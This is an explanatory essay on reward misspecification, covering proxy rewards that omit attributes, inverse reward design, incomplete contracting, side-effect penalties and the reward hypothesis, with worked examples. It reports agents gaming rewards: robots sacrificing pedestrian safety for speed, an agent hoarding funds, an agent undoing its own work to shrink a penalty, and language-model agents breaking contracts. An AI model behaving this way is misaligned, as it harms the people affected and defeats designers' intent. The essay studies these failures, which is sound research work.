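A criterion that leaves something out can fail even where nothing is random, permanent or new. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world but can reward a robot for only $J$ of them. The person's utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute of the state $s$. Resources are limited, so the robot can only reach states where $C(s)\le 0$, and $C$ also rises with every attribute. The robot increases its reward, called the proxy, as far as this limit allows.

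If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from its reward will be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that it gets rewarded for.

For example, suppose a delivery company cares about speed $x$ and pedestrian safety $y$, with $x+y\le 10$ and

$$U=10-2^{5-x}-2^{5-y}.$$

Each extra point of speed or safety helps half as much as the one before. The company starts with a slow, very safe service and rewards its robots only for speed.

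| Speed | Safety | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 7 | 3 | 5.75 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0 | −22 |
| 15 | −5 | −1,014 |

The proxy works well at first because the service was too slow. Past 5 points of speed, the safety lost with every further gain outweighs the benefit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove exactly when this loss has no limit. For any level of utility $u$, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ must be compact, which here means roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or has utility below $u$. An omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. If safety in the example could not drop below 4, the robots would stop at a speed of 6, where utility is 7.5, and the company would still be better off than at the start.

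Diminishing returns are what make the example satisfy the compactness condition. If utility were simply $x+y$, the company could trade safety for speed forever without any loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds if the value of improving each attribute, relative to the resources it uses, never increases and eventually falls to zero. (They also assume that attributes contribute separately to utility and cost, and that each improvement uses at least some minimum amount of resources.)

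If safety cannot fall below 0, every run of the example reaches a speed of 10 and stays there, so the reward process is asymptotically ergodic. The robots could also return to the starting state if someone changed the reward. The omission alone causes the failure, as it did when rubrics rewarded completeness and answers became long and inaccurate.

A reward can also go wrong by including a means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy that gives a small reward for an intermediate goal, so the agent stays there. Suppose a charity's agent earns 1,000 points for building a clinic, then needs about 100 months to raise the money for another. If it also earns 50 points for each month it holds the money, it does better by never spending it, because building clinics earns little more than 10 points a month on average. Irreversibility doesn't cause this failure,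 since the agent could build the clinic at any time.

The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) records a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings. The unlimited losses depend on a robot that never stops optimising. A robot that stopped after two points of improvement would leave the company at its best possible result. The model shows the damage an incomplete reward can do under sustained optimisation, but a designer can't use it to predict how soon that damage will start in a particular system.

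### Correcting the reward in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the person change the reward at regular intervals. To choose which attributes to reward, the person compares their sensitivities,

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

which measure how much utility an attribute adds for the resources it uses. At the start of the delivery example, the sensitivity of speed is about 2.8 and that of safety about 0.17, so the company should reward speed. When both reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the company should stop.

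If the company looks again after two points of change, its service is at the best possible balance, but if it waits for five, utility has already dropped to 1.9, well below where it began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore require the robot to change the world slowly enough for people to react.

The robot must also be efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise a rewarded one. A wasteful robot might greatly reduce safety for a tiny gain in speed. If a robot could behave in the worst possible way, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, which gains nothing.

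In the model, a company that waited too long to make a correction could reward safety for a while and return to the balance it wanted. It could not do that if the loss of safety had killed a pedestrian. The person in the model also knows every attribute and how much each one matters, and the only difficulty is telling the robot about them all. The proof therefore supports regular correction when a designer knows more than she can write into the reward, but it doesn't cover harms she would not recognise.

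*Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can define in advance the errors of an AI that keeps generating new things, such as one that makes one scientific discovery after another. It adds that earlier constraints may become outdated as the system changes, and that a safety test shows only how the system behaved at the time. The paper recommends that developers keep looking for risks and adapting the system's constraints. It also argues that such a system can't be fast, novel and safe all at once, since people need time to check what it produces.

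This is a good argument for continued checking, but the claim about errors is too strong. One of the paper's own examples of an unsafe discovery is a recipe for a dangerous new virus. A designer can forbid such recipes in advance without knowing any of them, though she may need an expert to recognise one.

### Treating the reward as evidence

A robot might avoid some mistakes if it treated its reward as a clue to what the designer wanted. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assume that a designer chooses a reward because it produces good behaviour in the situations she has in mind. The reward may not be a reliable guide to what she wants in other situations.

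They write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares a robot crosses. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ the weights that express what she really wants, and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in the training world. They assume that

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right),$$

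so a designer is more likely to write weights that lead to results she values. A larger $\beta$ means a more skilful designer. Using Bayes' rule, the robot can then work backwards from the written weights to a probability for each possible set of true ones:

$$P(w^*=w\mid\tilde w)\propto\frac{\exp\left(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi\right)}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

$P(w)$ is the robot's initial belief. $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written, so the robot accounts for how well the alternatives would have done.

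Suppose a designer trains a robot on grass and dirt and never thinks of lava. The robot initially treats +5, 0 and −5 as equally likely values for a lava square. The training world has no lava, so all three values fit the designer's choice equally well and their probabilities stay the same. The robot then reaches a shortcut that crosses one lava square and saves time worth 3 points. The lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximised expected reward would take the shortcut. A robot that planned for the worst case would value the shortcut at 3 − 5 = −2 and go round.

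Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning for this reason. In their hardest tests, the robot had no label for lava and saw each square only as 50 numbers. The designer's reward gave 1 point for the target and 0.1 for dirt, and subtracted 0.2 for grass. In new worlds where 5 per cent of the squares were lava, a robot that treated this reward as evidence of what the designer wanted avoided lava much better than one that took it literally. Both did worse when the designer based the reward on a classifier that had to label every square as grass, dirt or target, because it could label lava as the target.

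Worst-case planning makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a giant pot of gold. They suggest asking the designer about such cases. The rewards the robot considers must also include one close to the right one. If the robot described terrain only by amounts of red, green and blue, there might be no weighted sum of those colours that expresses a dislike of lava.

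*Inverse Reward Design* shows how a fixed reward can be useful beyond the cases its author considered. Its method still requires someone to make other choices in advance, including the features, the range of possible rewards and a description of the training environment.

### What contracts leave to courts and customs

People have long worked with incomplete instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a seemingly complete contract such as "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you \$200". Neither side intends the farmer to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas, but the contract leaves out these exceptions.

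Some gaps in a contract exist because nobody thought of a situation or because covering it would cost too much. Others are deliberate. The two sides may expect to know more later and prefer to renegotiate then, or to let a court decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think a designer faces a similar choice between writing a fuller reward now and waiting for better information. Waiting is sensible for a robot still in the laboratory, but less so for one that might do permanent harm in the meantime.

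Economists warn against rewarding whatever is easy to measure. A school that pays teachers according to test scores may get more test practice and less creative work, so a fixed salary can be better. Similarly, the designers of a self-driving car may need to reward speed less strongly than they could, because they can't measure courtesy to other drivers as well.

Suppose someone pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase appears in her path. She walks around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention it. She knows that if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed, and she can work out what her employer would consider reasonable. Courts and customs have in effect added a term to her contract. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes has no such term, so it will knock over a vase in its way.

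Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that giving a robot a complete set of social norms would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want robots that can find out which norms apply and use them to fill gaps. Such a robot could deal with situations its designer had not listed, as courts regularly do. However, a court usually rules after the damage is done, so its rulings prevent similar damage only if people or robots change their behaviour because of them.

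More recent papers apply the comparison to language models. According to *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), a complete contract would need the right action and reward for every possible pair of input and output, and there are far too many pairs to list. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that the law handles incomplete instructions with rules about what authority an agent can reasonably assume and with penalties for misbehaviour. It warns against treating AI systems as equivalent to human agents, and suggests that shopping agents should also have duties of loyalty and disclosure.

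An agent that understands a norm may still not follow it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested language-model agents that negotiated and carried out contracts in ordinary language. The agents often left out contingencies they could easily have included, and they broke contracts when it was convenient. Their contracts were worth less than those of a simple program that made concessions by a fixed rule. The paper concludes that such agents will need institutional incentives to keep their agreements, partly because their owners may profit when they break them. A model's general knowledge of human customs may therefore not be enough to fill the gaps in its reward.

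### Penalties for lost options

A designer who can't list every harm could instead penalise the agent for closing off possibilities. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed such a penalty in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018). It compares the agent's state $s$ with a baseline state $b$, which might be the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

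$$d(s,b)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\big(R(b,x)-R(s,x),\,0\big).$$

$S$ is the set of all states, and $R(s,x)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$, from 0 for impossible to 1 for immediate. The agent loses $\beta d$ points, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a robot can stand in ten places in a room with one vase, which may be intact or broken, making 20 possible states. Ignoring distances, the robot can reach all 20 while the vase is intact but only ten after breaking it, so $d$ is 10/20, or 0.5. With $\beta=20$, the penalty for breaking the vase is 10 points, and the robot will go around it if the detour loses fewer than 10 points. There is no penalty for moving a box if the robot can move it back.

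The agent's behavior depended on the baseline, the state with which the penalty compared the world. In one simulated grid, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because eating it would be irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a belt could collect the reward and then put the vase back to reduce the penalty, since the vase would have broken without the agent. Using what would happen if the agent did nothing from the present step onwards as the baseline avoided both problems.

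Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), measure options by the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Apart from a scaling factor, the penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

where $Q_i$ is how well the agent could do at goal $i$ after the action, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The goals can be random, so the designer doesn't need to know which ones will matter. In later tests on large simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a version that used a single random goal still completed its task while avoiding many side effects.

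This penalty also applies when an action improves the agent's ability to pursue other goals. That can discourage an agent from gathering power, but it also discourages harmless improvements, such as charging a battery or clearing a blocked corridor.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield object that keeping one's impact small is sometimes wrong. The boxes might hold medical equipment that injured patients need immediately, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to the patients. The reachability penalty is 0.5 in both cases, because it is based on the number of states the robot can no longer reach, regardless of their value.

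The count also depends on how the designer describes the world. A description that ignores the robot's position might have nine states for an intact vase, one for each way it could face, and one state for a broken vase. Breaking the vase then loses nine of the ten states. If the description instead has one intact state and nine states for different heaps of shards, which the robot can rearrange freely, breaking the vase loses only one of the ten states, so the penalty for the same event is one-ninth as large.

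Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an ideal case in which the robot leaves every attribute omitted from the proxy unchanged. If the proxy equals the person's utility with those attributes held constant, every increase in the proxy is a real improvement. In the delivery example, however, holding safety at 7 would keep the robots at a speed of 3, although the company would benefit from giving up some safety for more speed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

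Penalties for lost options are a promising default where permanent damage is the main worry, because they don't require a list of things that might break. But the agent has to predict which options an action will remove. If an AI system that prescribes drugs fails to predict that one will damage a patient's kidneys, it won't apply a penalty for that damage.

### Whether one reward can express any goal

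Some researchers think that a rich enough reward can express any goal. Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal that the agent receives over time. Silver and colleagues claimed in 2021 that maximising reward can account for intelligence and all its abilities.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a goal for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. A reward that depends only on the latest observation and action can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

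- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** mixing both options with the same chance of something else doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same event before two histories may shrink the difference between them by a factor that depends on the event, but never reverses it.

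The utility $u$ of an event $t$ followed by a history $h$ is then

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the event and $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, is the factor in the last axiom. This covers ordinary totals, discounted rewards and averages. It also covers the growth criterion for the coin toss, if the reward for each round is the change in the logarithm of wealth. Sutton's hypothesis is therefore compatible with the argument that maximising expected wealth is a mistake.

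Some sensible goals violate the independence axiom. Suppose a company wants its robot to earn as much as possible while averaging no more than one accident per thousand trips. A safe policy earns 5 points a trip with no accidents, and a fast one earns 10 points with two accidents per thousand trips, so the company prefers the safe policy because the fast one exceeds the limit. Now suppose that, under either policy, a coin toss decides whether the robot stays in its depot, earning nothing and causing no accidents. The fast policy now averages one accident per thousand, which is allowed, and earns 5 points to the safe policy's 2.5. The company now prefers the fast policy, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that a single reward cannot always represent a goal that limits average harm.

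Bowling and colleagues also discuss a penalty for variance. An agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses a reward of 0 or 1 itself. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the penalty is more than twice the variance, choosing the opposite is better, so the best choice depends on the first reward. They attribute this to the fifth axiom and say that adding the first reward to the state solves the problem.

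That works for this example, but a variance penalty also violates independence. If the penalty is three times the variance, a certain total of 1 scores 1 and an even chance of 1 or 2 scores 0.75, so the certain total is better. If both options instead come with a 50 per cent chance of a total of 10, the first scores about −55.3 and the second about −48.8, so the second is now better, because 2 is closer to 10 than 1 is. Taking the past into account doesn't remove this reversal.

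*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that accepting the reward hypothesis means giving up goals whose parts cannot be compared or measured on one scale. For example, someone who can't rank justice against mercy, and isn't indifferent between them, violates the completeness axiom. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that an agent has to act anyway, so its designer must settle the trade-off. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) separates the five axioms from the assumptions that connect rewards to preferences over policies, and says that researchers have not fully explored alternatives to those assumptions.

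Even for a goal that satisfies every axiom, the theorem proves only that a suitable reward exists. Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient method for constructing it, but the method requires the person's preferences as input. A camera with 100 black-and-white pixels can produce about $10^{30}$ different images. Anything that happens in front of it, however new, will appear as some sequence of those images, so in one sense the possible histories are known in advance. But the designer would still need preferences between sequences showing things she doesn't understand. A mine inspector in 1890 might have seen a photographic plate darken beside a piece of ore, but would have had no reason to prefer that the plate stay clear.

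The theorem doesn't require the designer to write the reward down beforehand. In one version, she observes events and rewards the agent as they happen, so she can wait until she sees something before deciding how good it is. But the theorem assumes that her preferences stay the same. If the inspector later learned what the dark plate meant and began to care about it, the old reward would no longer represent what he wanted.
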